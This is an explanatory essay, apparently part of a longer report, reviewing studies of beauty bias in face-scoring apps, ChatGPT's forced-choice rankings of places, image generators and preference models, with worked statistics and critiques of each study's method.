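Ryan-Mosley's *I asked an AI to tell me how beautiful I am* (MIT Technology Review, 2021) examined the growing business of scoring faces and found its calculations unreliable. The companies it covered included Face++ and Qoves. Dazed describes Face++'s Beauty Score as a test-stage product that measured details such as the contour of the upper lip and recommended make-up. Smith Brain Trust's *The Ugly Side of Beauty AI* (2021) reports that such services suggest anything from make-up to surgery. Input's account of the MIT Technology Review investigation says the services assess features such as puffy eyelids and the sharpness of the jawline. It calls the algorithms biased by race, age and weight, but gives no scores by group.

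Lauren Rhue, who studies information systems at the University of Maryland, made a different objection, which Maryland Today summarises as the replacement of many beholders by "a single electronic gaze". Suppose ten people each find 30% of faces beautiful, and their tastes are unrelated. The chance that at least one of them finds a given face beautiful is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If ten apps all use the same scorer, with a cut-off that 30% of faces pass, the chance is 30%. People's tastes overlap, so the real difference is smaller. But about half of the variation in people's ratings of faces is private taste, and a shared scorer removes all of it. Faces that a minority of people love would lose the most.

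By 2026 the main customers seemed to be teenagers. Austria (2026), in *A Looksmaxxing App Promised I Could Be Hot in 90 Days*, an opinion piece for MedPage Today, describes trying LooksMax AI, Umax and PSL, three apps that rate faces and sell plans for improving them. Umax had an estimated 200,000 downloads in a single month. None of the three meaningfully checked the user's age. Before assessing a face, all three showed examples of success with symmetrical features, prominent bones, light eyes and fair skin. Austria could not see a score without paying, so the article is evidence of the ideal the apps advertise, but not of how they score people of different races. These examples could narrow the beauty standard even if the apps scored all races evenly.

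The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026) describes websites that compare two users' AI beauty scores live and declare a winner, while viewers mock the loser in the chat.

FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* discloses more than most face scorers. It explains that its model learned from thousands of photographs rated by 60 people, which would fit SCUT-FBP5500, though the match may be a coincidence. It also tells users not to compare people across demographic groups. That advice is sound given how such ratings are made, but anyone can still upload a friend's picture alongside their own and compare the scores.

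*Developer Claims TikTok Secretly Rates How Attractive You Are* (Charles, 2026) reports a software developer's allegation that TikTok's AI secretly estimates users' attractiveness, age, gender and mood from their faces, with troubling biases. Nobody has established that this is true. If it were, any effect on a group's esteem would depend on what TikTok did with the estimates, for example whether it used them to choose whose videos people see.

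None of these apps appears to have published its scores by race or gender, and no outside audit has reported them. Chatbots have had somewhat more scrutiny. People now ask them to judge their looks, and Futurism's *Talking Body* mentions women in their early thirties who were pleased with ChatGPT's criticism. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared chatbots' ratings of 102 faces with those of 2,513 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges* that the chatbots ranked the faces well but scored them too high.

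Raising every face's score by the same amount would still leave the groups with unequal label rates. In the example with a spread of 0.07 and a cut-off of 0.64, adding 0.1 to every score raises the rates from 0.5% and 2.3% to about 13% and 28%. The ratio between them falls by half, but the difference grows from 2 percentage points to 16.

It is hard to tell from these faces whether the chatbots flatter all races equally. About 69 of the 102 are white and 13 are Black, so the margin of error on a difference between the two groups is around ±0.6 standard deviations. That is wider than any of the racial gaps Hamel and Busch found on FairFace.

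## ChatGPT's answers on where people are more beautiful

Unlike taggers and beauty scorers, a chatbot can compare the looks of whole populations without a photograph, because its language model has learned from vast amounts of text which words tend to go with which places. In *The silicon gaze* (January 2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham asked ChatGPT to make 311 comparisons between places, including where people are more beautiful. They report that in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro the model favoured neighbourhoods with more white or affluent residents. The title adapts the "male gaze" of feminist film theory to describe a view of the world shaped by a model's training data, designers and owners.

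ChatGPT's answers bear on a group's esteem more directly than missing tags do, because a one-word answer to "Which city has more beautiful people?" ranks one city's people above another's.

### Two queries for every pair

Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, through the API that other companies' software uses to access it. Each query named two places, as in "Which country has more beautiful people, Germany or Brazil?" In a separate instruction, they told the model to reply with only a name and added, "You have to pick one."

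In early trials, the model always chose the first-named country on some questions. The researchers therefore asked about each pair twice, once in each order. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost one if the model chose it neither time.

| Reply to "Germany or Brazil?" | Reply to "Brazil or Germany?" | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Brazil | −1 | +1 |
| Germany | Germany | +1 | −1 |
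| Germany | Brazil | 0 | 0 |
| Brazil | Germany | 0 | 0 |

A country's score is the sum of its points against the other 196 countries, so it can range from −196 to 196. A model that always picked the first name would give every country a score of zero.

The researchers asked the model about every pair of the 197 countries in both orders, so each question took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries. They could have asked far fewer if the model's choices had been transitive, but their tests showed that choosing A over B and B over C did not guarantee choosing A over C. The same formula gives the number of queries for the other places.

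| Places | Number | Queries per question |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 197 | 38,612 |
| US cities | 91 | 8,190 |
| UK cities | 79 | 6,162 |
| New York neighbourhoods | 73 | 5,256 |
| London neighbourhoods | 51 | 2,550 |
| US states | 50 | 2,450 |
| Rio de Janeiro neighbourhoods | 38 | 1,406 |
| Brazilian states | 27 | 702 |

These add up to 65,328 queries per question, and 311 questions bring the total to 20.3 million.

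### How a slight leaning becomes a high rank

The scores show which place the model chose, but not how probable that choice was. A language model gives each possible reply a probability and then draws one. Before the draw, a setting called temperature, T, adjusts the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. Kerche and colleagues set T to 0.1 to make the replies consistent, which raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling.

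If the model leans 60% to 40% towards Brazil in both orders, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

| Model's leaning towards Brazil | Chance of the reply "Brazil" at T = 0.1 | Chance that Brazil wins the point |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 36% |
| 55% | 88% | 78% |
| 60% | 98% | 97% |

If ChatGPT's underlying probability of choosing a country over each rival were 60%, that country would score about 189 out of 196 at the low temperature used. It would score about 39 at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers got the same reply 97% of the time when they repeated a query, but at such a low temperature even quite weak leanings could produce that consistency. Like Hamel and Busch's significance tests, the rankings do not show how large the differences are.

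### Neighbourhoods, cities and countries

The article shows which neighbourhoods ranked highest and lowest for beauty in each of the three cities. Kerche and colleagues add that the pattern stayed the same when they asked which neighbourhoods had uglier, more ignorant or smellier people, presumably with the order reversed.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Jailbreak ChatGPT to Find Out Which State Has the Laziest People* lists some of the places ChatGPT ranked by how beautiful their people are. Among New York neighborhoods, SoHo and the West Village ranked highest, and Jamaica and Tottenville ranked lowest. Among American cities, Los Angeles and New York ranked highest, while Detroit and Laredo, on the Mexican border, were near the bottom. San Diego was in the top five, according to Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego* (2026).

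Gizmodo describes the two lowest-ranked New York neighbourhoods as more diverse. This is true of Jamaica, in Queens, but Tottenville, at the far end of Staten Island, is mostly white. One exception does not refute the pattern, but it suggests other explanations. SoHo and the West Village are famous for fashion shops and celebrity residents, while few people outside New York have heard of Tottenville. The model's answers may also reflect the beauty of a place rather than of its people, which would raise San Diego's ranking.

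Kerche and colleagues did not test these possibilities. They describe their discussion as interpretive and leave correlations with other statistics to later work. Kerche and Graham's press release for the study, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), is less careful and says that the neighbourhood rankings "closely align with existing social and racial divides". Establishing this would require comparing all 73 New York scores with each neighbourhood's income and share of white residents. Because white New Yorkers are richer on average, the comparison would have to include both at once to show whether race matters beyond income.

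The article has country maps for bread, poetry and stinginess, among other things, but not for beauty. The press release says that ChatGPT systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions on questions ranging from beauty to safety, but does not list the countries that ranked highly for beauty. The rankings are also on a public website.

### Pattern bias and trope bias

Kerche and colleagues propose five kinds of bias to explain their rankings, two of which matter most for beauty. Pattern bias comes from how a language model learns. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a text, and software adjusts it to make the actual word more probable. If writers put "beautiful" near one city's name ten times as often as near another's, the first city becomes the more probable answer to a question about beauty. Training doesn't check whether the writers were right, or whether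 they were describing the city's people or its skyline.

Trope bias is the repetition of familiar stereotypes, such as "tall, blond Swedes". Developers train models to avoid hateful statements, but the models can still produce clichés that sound harmless or even flattering. Kerche and colleagues use trope bias to explain the neighbourhood results. They argue that the model repeats an old association of whiteness and wealth with beauty, and of poorer or non-white areas with a lack of it.

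Pattern bias and trope bias overlap, as the researchers acknowledge, because a stereotype is also a frequent pattern of words. Pattern bias explains how an association enters the model, and trope bias explains why it survives the developer's later training. Both explanations are plausible, but the rankings alone don't establish either. The researchers couldn't inspect OpenAI's training data, but a partial test would be to count how often each neighbourhood's name appears near words for good-looking people in a public collection of web text, and see whether the counts predict the scores better than income or race does.

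### Ties and refusals

ChatGPT did not always follow the instruction to pick one. It answered "Japan" when asked whether Australia or South Korea had better sushi. Some replies were "Neither" or an apology, and others ran to hundreds of words.

Kerche and colleagues classified about 16% of the country comparisons as ties or refusals. These were most common on insulting questions about people, such as who was uglier, more stupid, lazier or stingier. They were rarest on questions about whole societies, such as safety and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the developer trains a model towards the replies that human raters prefer, but they had no access to the details of OpenAI's training that could confirm this.

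Combining refusals and ties in one figure makes the cause harder to identify. A refusal suggests that the model has learned to avoid the question, but a tie can arise because the model picked whichever country was named first both times. A model that doesn't associate ugliness with one country more than the other would produce many ties even if it hadn't been trained to be polite.

Refusals may also depend more on how a question is worded than on the ranking requested. Calling one country's people more beautiful sounds like a compliment, but it implies that the other's are less so. If a model refuses to say who is uglier but readily says who is more beautiful, the user can still infer the insult. This matters for refusal as a remedy, which a later section discusses.

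### Whether forcing an answer creates the result

People who ask ChatGPT about beauty do not usually tell it to reply with one name. When Kerche and colleagues asked the ordinary app for the best country in the world without that instruction, it gave a long reply with several criteria and different countries for each, though all the countries were rich and most were Western.

In Axios' *Study finds ChatGPT reflects stereotypes of U.S. cities and countries* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that research with forced-choice prompts and older models "doesn't reflect how ChatGPT is typically used". The company also said it was still improving how ChatGPT handles subjective comparisons. The statement, as quoted, gives no figures for newer models.

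Kerche and colleagues concede that forcing ChatGPT to choose suppresses nuance and may hide the effects of attempts to reduce bias. They argue that the API is a public product and that queries sent through it are part of how people collectively use ChatGPT. They also argue that the method reveals associations that polite replies conceal. The second argument is stronger, but it fits poorly with their stated aim of imitating ordinary users, who would rarely instruct ChatGPT to make such a choice.

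Research on hiring shows that the answers a model is allowed to give can strongly affect the results. *Beyond the Name* (2026) had nine models compare pairs of résumés with cues to the applicants' ethnic background. When the models could declare a tie, seven of them did so at least 94% of the time. When they had to choose, they mostly picked whichever candidate came first, and one comparison produced what looked like severe discrimination, which disappeared when ties were allowed.

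The beauty study is better protected against this problem because no place gets a point if the model simply picks the first name, so something other than order must have produced its rankings. But a model that would have called nearly every pair equal may still slightly favor one place, and the low temperature makes it choose that place regularly.

The forced answers are therefore good evidence that the model associates some places with beauty more than others, but they are a poor guide to what users see. They matter most where software requires a short answer, such as a quiz app that shows only the winner. To study ordinary conversations, a researcher could ask the same question many times without the instruction and count how many replies name a winner. Kerche and colleagues recommend open-ended questions for future work.

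### Ratings of residents' attractiveness

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) asked five models to rate the average attractiveness of residents at 2,000 inhabited locations around the world, on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and surroundings. The prompt required a number, but the models did not have to choose between places. They could give every place the same rating, and they sometimes refused to answer.

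The researchers compared the ratings with infant survival, which they used as a stand-in for living conditions. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Correlation with infant survival | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.44 | 0.32 |
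| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The models consistently rated residents of Africa as less attractive than residents of Europe. Africa also has lower infant survival, so the correlation cannot show whether the models were responding to poverty, race or another difference between the continents.

The bias score accounts for the size of the differences, unlike Kerche and colleagues' ranks. It is ρ × MAD × a², where ρ is the correlation, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of prompts that the model answered. Gemini Pro's score of 0.36 and correlation of 0.50 give MAD × a² = 0.72. If it answered every prompt, its ratings were on average about 0.7 points from their mean on a scale of nearly ten, and if it refused some, they were further away.

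GPT-4 Turbo's score of zero means that it gave nearly the same rating everywhere or seldom answered. Manvi and colleagues still found that it favored some places when they averaged the possible first digits of its ratings, weighted by probability. Suppose a model gives one town a 5 with 90% probability and a 6 with 10%, and another town a 5 with 95% and a 6 with 5%. Users would nearly always see a 5 for both, but the averages are 5.10 and 5.05. With these averages, the correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's ratings and infant survival rose from 0.11 to 0.35. If forced to choose between the two towns, a model might well pick the first because of this small difference.

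### Newer models and a different order

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat. The researchers put six of the comparisons, including which country has more beautiful people, to five models from other developers: two versions of Meta's Llama, the Chinese model Qwen3, the French model Mistral Small 4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They covered 15 countries and asked about each pair 20 times in both orders. In one condition the models answered the plain question, and in the others they answered while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason at some length before choosing.

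Four of the six questions were about taste: beauty, vibes, coolness and culture. On these four combined, Mistral, Qwen and Claude leaned towards the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so the results do not fit a simple preference for rich Western countries. Compared with their own averages, all five models shifted towards richer countries on the plain question and towards poorer ones in the video script. The plain question most resembles Kerche and colleagues' method, so their audit may have measured ChatGPT near the Western end of its range.

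On beauty alone, both Llama models and Mistral ranked Brazil above at least 13 of the 14 other countries. That looks more like trope bias than a preference for wealth, given Brazil's reputation for beaches and carnival. It doesn't show that the language models rate darker-skinned people highly, because Brazil's population is mixed and its best-known fashion models are often light-skinned. A reputation for good looks may also do little for a country's standing in other respects, just as the image taggers' extra compliments for women may do little for theirs.

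Other rankings depended on the model. When they gave the same answer in both orders, the smaller Llama model always chose Switzerland over Nigeria, and Mistral always chose Nigeria over Switzerland. The larger Llama model ranked Saudi Arabia below all 14 other countries and gave no consistent answer in its favour. A user's impression of where people are beautiful could therefore depend on which chatbot they ask.

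The models also answered less consistently about beauty than about facts. Each model had 10,500 chances per question to give the same answer in both orders. The share of consistent answers ranged from 58% for Qwen to 80% for Claude on beauty, and from 89% for the Llama models to 99% for Claude on life expectancy. However, for three models, the beauty question produced the fewest significant differences between tasks of the six questions. Out of ten comparisons, Trhlik and colleagues found none of these differences for the smaller Llama model, one for Mistral and four for Claude.

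Trhlik and colleagues still made the models they tested pick a winner, so their study does not answer OpenAI's objection about forced choice. It also includes no OpenAI models. Kerche and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o and found that about 3% of the choices differed, but they used a single question, about which places were friendlier to LGBTQ+ people. No one seems to have published a repeat of the beauty question on OpenAI's current models, so the company's claim that they behave differently remains publicly untested.

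## Attractive and unattractive faces in image generators

A text-to-image generator does the reverse of an image tagger, producing a face from a word such as "attractive". The word doesn't specify age, skin tone or nose width, so the model has to supply them. Someone who types "an attractive woman" therefore sees a beauty standard directly, whereas a tagger's standard only becomes apparent across many photographs.

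### How a word becomes a face

In rough outline, the Stable Diffusion models discussed below learn from captioned pictures to which software has added random noise. They learn to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise in a few dozen steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption. If most of the people captioned as attractive in the training pictures are young and light-skinned, a prompt for an attractive person tends to produce a young, light-skinned face.

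The faces a generator produces for the prompt "a beautiful person" depend on how often each group is labeled beautiful in captions and on how many training pictures show each group. Suppose 80% of the people in the training pictures are white and 20% are Black, and 30% of the white people and 15% of the Black people are labeled beautiful. Out of every 100 people, 24 white people and 3 Black people would have the label. A generator that copied these proportions would produce a white face for that prompt 24 times out of 27, or 89% of the time. If both groups were labeled beautiful at the same rate, the figure would still be 80%.

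An auditor can separate the two causes by also prompting the generator for "a person". In this example, the odds of a white face are 4 to 1 for "a person" and 8 to 1 for "a beautiful person". Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, the ratio between the label rates in the captions.

Generators can also exaggerate such differences. Developers use a setting called guidance to make pictures fit the prompt more closely, which roughly raises the label rates to a power. With a power of 3, the twofold difference in label rates becomes eightfold (2³ = 8), and the odds that a "beautiful" person is white become 32 to 1, or 97%.

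*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 audit by Bianchi and others in which the prompt "an attractive person" produced faces close to a white ideal.

### Ten trait words and 26,400 faces

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied two open models, Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 2022 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 2024. Every prompt had the form "Front photo of a [trait] [race] [gender]", where the race was Asian, Black or white and the gender was woman or man. The ten traits were attractive, intelligent, trustworthy, sociable, happy and the "un-" form of each. Neutral prompts left the trait out. Each model generated 200 faces for each of the 66 prompts.

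The researchers wanted to know whether the models have something like the attractiveness halo effect, so that "an intelligent woman" comes out looking more like "an attractive woman" than like "an unattractive woman". They cropped each picture to the face and converted it into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. Two programs did this separately: CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and ArcFace, which learned to recognise faces. For each group and trait, the researchers then calculated

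L = E‖e(trait) − e(unattractive)‖ − E‖e(trait) − e(attractive)‖

Here e is a face's embedding, the double bars mean the straight-line distance between two embeddings, and E is the average over all 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of faces. If the faces of "intelligent" Black women are on average 9 units from those of "unattractive" ones and 7 from those of "attractive" ones, L is 9 − 7 = 2. A positive L means the trait's faces are, on average, nearer to the "attractive" ones.

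In both models and all six groups, faces generated for favourable traits were more similar to the attractive faces, and those generated for unfavourable traits were more similar to the unattractive ones. The pattern held with both CLIP and ArcFace, and every result was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men.

Facial expressions may explain part of the pattern, since a model is likely to draw a happy or sociable person, and perhaps an attractive one, with a smile. But they cannot explain all of it. Stable Diffusion 2.1 conveyed "unhappy" mainly with frowns and downturned mouths, while version 3.5 also made unhappy people look older and less groomed, and showed the women without make-up.

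The study makes comparisons only within each group, for example between pictures of "intelligent" and "attractive" Black women. It can't show whether the models draw one race as more attractive than another, or whether "attractive" Black women have lighter skin than "unattractive" ones. The second question matters most for the beauty standard, and measuring skin tone in the existing pictures would answer it.

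A separate measure, based on correlations between embeddings, shows how strongly attractiveness is linked to good traits in each group. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the CLIP values were 0.084 for Asian women, 0.053 for Black women and 0.013 for white women. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025), in *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, had already found a weak and inconsistent link for white women in that version. They noted that its white faces were more varied, which may point to gaps in the training data for other races.

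The 2026 study's figures for version 3.5 hardly support its conclusion that the pattern affects Black and Asian women most. The CLIP values were 0.061 for Black women, 0.052 for Asian women and 0.051 for white women, and white men had the highest value, 0.065.

### Faces for prompts that don't mention looks

Neutral prompts produce the faces a user gets without asking for good looks. In version 2.1, these faces were mostly closer to the unattractive ones, for both women and men. In version 3.5, women's neutral faces had moved closer to the attractive ones, while men's mostly had not. This table gives the correlation differences for version 3.5, where a positive number means that neutral faces resemble the attractive faces more than the unattractive ones.

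| Neutral faces, version 3.5 | CLIP | ArcFace |
|---|---|---|
| White women | +0.021 | +0.073 |
| Asian women | +0.003 | +0.068 |
| Black women | +0.006 | +0.049 |
| White men | below zero | +0.014 |
| Black men | below zero | +0.012 |
| Asian men | below zero | −0.011 |

Doh and colleagues interpret this as default beautification of women, but the differences are small. Even the value of 0.003 counts as highly significant, because the test treats thousands of pairs as separate observations although they involve only a few hundred faces. The test also looks only for a shift towards attractiveness, so it could not have detected a shift in the other direction.

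Another problem with averaging over pairs is that L depends on how much the faces within each group vary. Suppose the attractive faces all look alike and lie 10 units west of a neutral face. The unattractive faces are centred 10 units to the east, but half lie 10 units north of that centre and half lie 10 units south. The neutral face is midway between the two centres, yet its average distance is 10 to the attractive faces and 14.1 to the unattractive ones. L is then +4.1 only because the attractive faces are more uniform.

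This has little effect on the comparison of good and bad traits, since it pushes L in the same direction for both, but it makes the neutral result less certain. The 2025 study avoided the problem by measuring distances between the centres of the groups. Repeating that calculation for version 3.5 would show whether the drift is real.

The faces in version 3.5 also looked younger than those in version 2.1, for both women and men, according to age estimates from the program FairFace. Favourable traits generally produced younger faces too, especially for women. The researchers link the change between versions to stricter selection of training pictures, which for version 3.5 included ranking them by aesthetic quality. This explanation is plausible, but the versions also differ in size and design, and the developer has not disclosed version 3.5's training data.

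In this study, "attractive" means whatever the model draws for the word, because the researchers did not measure attractiveness or have anyone rate the faces. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* later ran three automated scorers on 26,382 usable images from the same collection. All three clearly separated the "attractive" faces from the "unattractive" ones, so the generators' standard of attractiveness at least resembles the one scorers learn from human raters.

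Prompts with the word "Asian" produced only faces that looked Chinese, Korean or Japanese. The results for Asian people therefore leave out South and Southeast Asians, and a user from India who asks for an attractive Asian woman will not see anyone who looks Indian.

### "Unattractive" Black women and gender classifiers

Doh and colleagues also ran the faces through three programs that classify gender, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the word in the prompt. The programs did well on men, but their accuracy on women varied widely with the trait and was lowest when one of the programs, InsightFace, classified Black women.

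| Prompt for a Black woman | InsightFace accuracy, version 2.1 | InsightFace accuracy, version 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39.5% | 58.5% |
| Unattractive | 53% | 10% |
| Unhappy | 9.5% | 1% |

InsightFace recognised 20 of the 200 "unattractive" Black women as women (10%). Its accuracy for Black women on the neutral prompt improved between the versions, so the newer image generator did not make all Black women harder to recognise. InsightFace was still much more accurate for white women on the neutral prompt, at 92.5% in version 3.5.

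A wrong answer from InsightFace could be due to the generator, if it drew a face that most people would also take for a man's. No human raters checked this. But FairFace, which also classifies gender, correctly classified between 88.7% and 99.7% of women's faces for the unfavourable traits in version 3.5, averaged over the three races. Most of the faces were therefore probably recognisable as women's, and much of the error came from InsightFace.

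A lack of make-up may explain why gender classifiers misclassify generated images of unattractive women. In the 2025 study, Doh and colleagues cited earlier research showing that gender classifiers rely heavily on cosmetics around women's eyes and lips. If a generator draws unattractive women without make-up, such a classifier loses its main evidence. Real women without make-up could be misclassified for the same reason, although synthetic faces cannot be used to measure how often.

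### Wide noses, narrow lips and the word "ugly"

Dinkar and colleagues studied beauty standards using 1,496 prompts about particular features, such as "a man with grey hair" or "a woman with narrow lips", with equal numbers for women, men and non-binary people. GPT-4 supplied favourable, unfavourable and neutral adjectives. They gave each prompt to two open image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Freepik's F-Lite, once as written and once after a language model had expanded it. This produced 5,984 pictures.

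Sixty young social media users in Britain, recruited as women or non-binary people, then rated 1,200 of the pictures, with three raters for each.

| What the raters judged | Result | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 86.5% in the three lightest of six types | 0.77 |
| Age | 74% between 18 and 34 | 0.67 |
| Nudity or a sexualised body | 22% in the upper half of a six-point scale | 0.57 |

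Raters' agreement on whether a person looked "exaggeratedly ugly" was only 0.31, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of about 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Asking people about skin tone has an advantage over measuring pixels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) warns that generators often apply cinematic lighting, which software can mistake for a difference in skin tone. A share of 86.5% would be unremarkable among photographs of people in Britain, but it is far from the world's mix of skin tones. The age figure is harder to excuse, because people over 34 are a large part of the population almost everywhere. F-Lite's developer says it trained the model only on pictures without sexual content.

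The comparisons between kinds of prompt are less reliable. Dinkar and colleagues report that prompts with unfavourable features, such as a wide nose, led to more sexualised pictures. They also report, to their surprise, that women described favourably looked more exaggeratedly ugly than several other groups. Their statistical software subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but they interpret the differences as the first minus the second. If their tables reproduce the software's output unchanged, these results are reversed, and neutral prompts for women gave the most sexualised pictures.

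The same question affects their test of whether generators resist unflattering features. They expected pictures to match such prompts poorly, but report that pictures of women with unfavourable features matched best. If the signs are reversed, those pictures matched worst, as they expected. Publishing the average rating for each group would settle the question.

Individual pictures suggest that the generators avoid, to some extent, features often seen as unattractive. The women drawn for "narrow lips" arguably had fuller ones, and some men with "deep wrinkles" had none. No picture for "a man with a hooked nose" showed a hooked nose, and one of the men had horns. *AI beauty*, a visual experiment with several generators, found that fewer than a quarter of the portraits of a woman with a wide nose had realistically wider features. Many of the others lacked the requested feature or looked like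 cartoons. For the prompt "beautiful woman", the generators produced strikingly similar images.

When an image generator fails to draw a wide nose, the cause may be a beauty standard, or the model may not have learned what the words refer to, since captions seldom mention noses. Asking for very narrow noses as well would help to tell these explanations apart. If the generator draws very narrow noses on request but not wide ones, the failure isn't due to poor understanding of the word "nose".

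Some developers also advise users to exclude ugliness from their pictures. Negative prompting lets a user list what a picture should not contain. At each step of generating the picture, the software makes one prediction for the prompt and another for the negative prompt, and moves the picture away from the second. Freepik's suggested list for F-Lite includes "deformed" and "disfigured face", and the list for another realistic image model includes "ugly".

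The recommended lists of negative prompts are partly practical, since they also help to prevent extra limbs. But "ugly" is an evaluative label, and including it moves the picture away from whatever the training pictures captioned with that word have in common. If captions use it for old or scarred faces, everyone who pastes in the list will get fewer such faces. Dinkar and colleagues did not use negative prompts, so their figures don't include this effect.

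### Current commercial generators

No audit from 2026 seems to have prompted the main commercial generators for a "beautiful" person and measured the skin tone and features of the results. The best evidence on current products comes from *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, which prompted 27 generators for people with a given background, sex and job, such as a Nigerian female lawyer, without mentioning looks.

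For part of the study, 550 Americans rated 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. The photographs of real people averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with at least ten rated pictures scored significantly higher. This fits the drift of women's neutral faces in Stable Diffusion 3.5, although here men's faces also scored above photographs. The table gives the human ratings for some recent generators and shows how much higher, on average, two automated scorers rated white faces than Black faces. One scorer was trained on SCUT-FBP5500 (scale of 1 to 5) and the other on MEBeauty (scale of 1 to 10).

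| Generator | Human rating | White lead, SCUT-trained scorer | White lead, MEBeauty-trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 4.91 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Midjourney v8 | 4.72 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | 4.62 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| FLUX.2 Klein 9B (Black Forest Labs) | 4.18 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 3.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 3.47 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

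The generated faces are generally very attractive. Averaged over the two scorers, 37% of the faces generated for female prompts scored higher than the median professional fashion model. A user who asks only for a nurse or a shop worker may therefore get someone who looks like a model.

White faces scored higher than Black faces on both scorers for all 27 generators. White faces ranked first on one scorer and Korean faces on the other, but Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces took the bottom three places on both, as they did on a third scorer trained on CelebA.

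These scorers are themselves biased, as their training data would suggest, so the study also ran them on photographs of real people. In those photographs, white faces scored 0.23 points higher than Black faces on the SCUT-trained scorer and 0.38 points higher on the other. The average gaps for generated faces were 0.61 and 0.74, so the generators seem to widen the gap.

It is less clear how much the generators widen the gap. Scores for generated faces vary more than scores for photographs, with 1.53 times the variance on the SCUT-trained scorer and 2.79 times on the other, and a wider spread enlarges any gap. Dividing the generated gaps by the square roots of these ratios reduces them to about 0.49 and 0.44. After this adjustment, the gap is still twice as large in generated faces as in photographs on the first scorer, but on the second it grows only from 0.38 to 0.44.

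The gap has narrowed in some newer releases and widened in others. It fell between Midjourney's versions 6 and 8, from 0.70 to 0.60 on the SCUT-trained scorer and from 0.92 to 0.71 on the other. It grew between Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 dev and FLUX.2, from 0.50 to 1.09 on the SCUT-trained scorer and from 0.48 to 1.59 on the other.

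## Preference scores that reward attractive faces

Developers often adjust an image generator after its main training so that people will like its pictures better. Because they cannot ask people about every picture, they use a preference model, which learns from human choices between images to score how much people will like a picture. Developers want this score to reflect picture quality and fit with the prompt. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that for pictures of faces, the score also tends to rise with the attractiveness of the person shown.

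Users never see these scores, just as nobody read the nightly tagger's labels in the earlier example. But a preference model can still narrow a beauty standard, because users see the faces that high scores favour.

### How choices become a score

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures and either chose one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The researchers trained a preference model called PickScore on 583,747 of these comparisons, from 4,375 users.

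PickScore gives each picture a score, s, for a given prompt. The predicted probability that someone will choose picture 1 over picture 2 is

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

The predicted probability that someone chooses one picture over another depends only on the difference between the two pictures' scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring picture 73%. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The data do not include anyone's reasons for choosing a picture.

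Suppose two portraits are equally sharp and match the prompt equally well, and 60% of users choose the one with the better-looking person. In the best-fitting scores, that portrait leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. A developer who generates both and keeps the higher-scoring one will always keep the portrait of the better-looking person, although 40% of users would have chosen the other.

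Developers also use preference scores to filter training pictures, compare generators and fine-tune them. The scores reflect some of what people want. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people who had not written the prompts and 56.8% for random guessing.

### Ranking photographs as if they were generated

Mannering and colleagues analysed answers from 47 people, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

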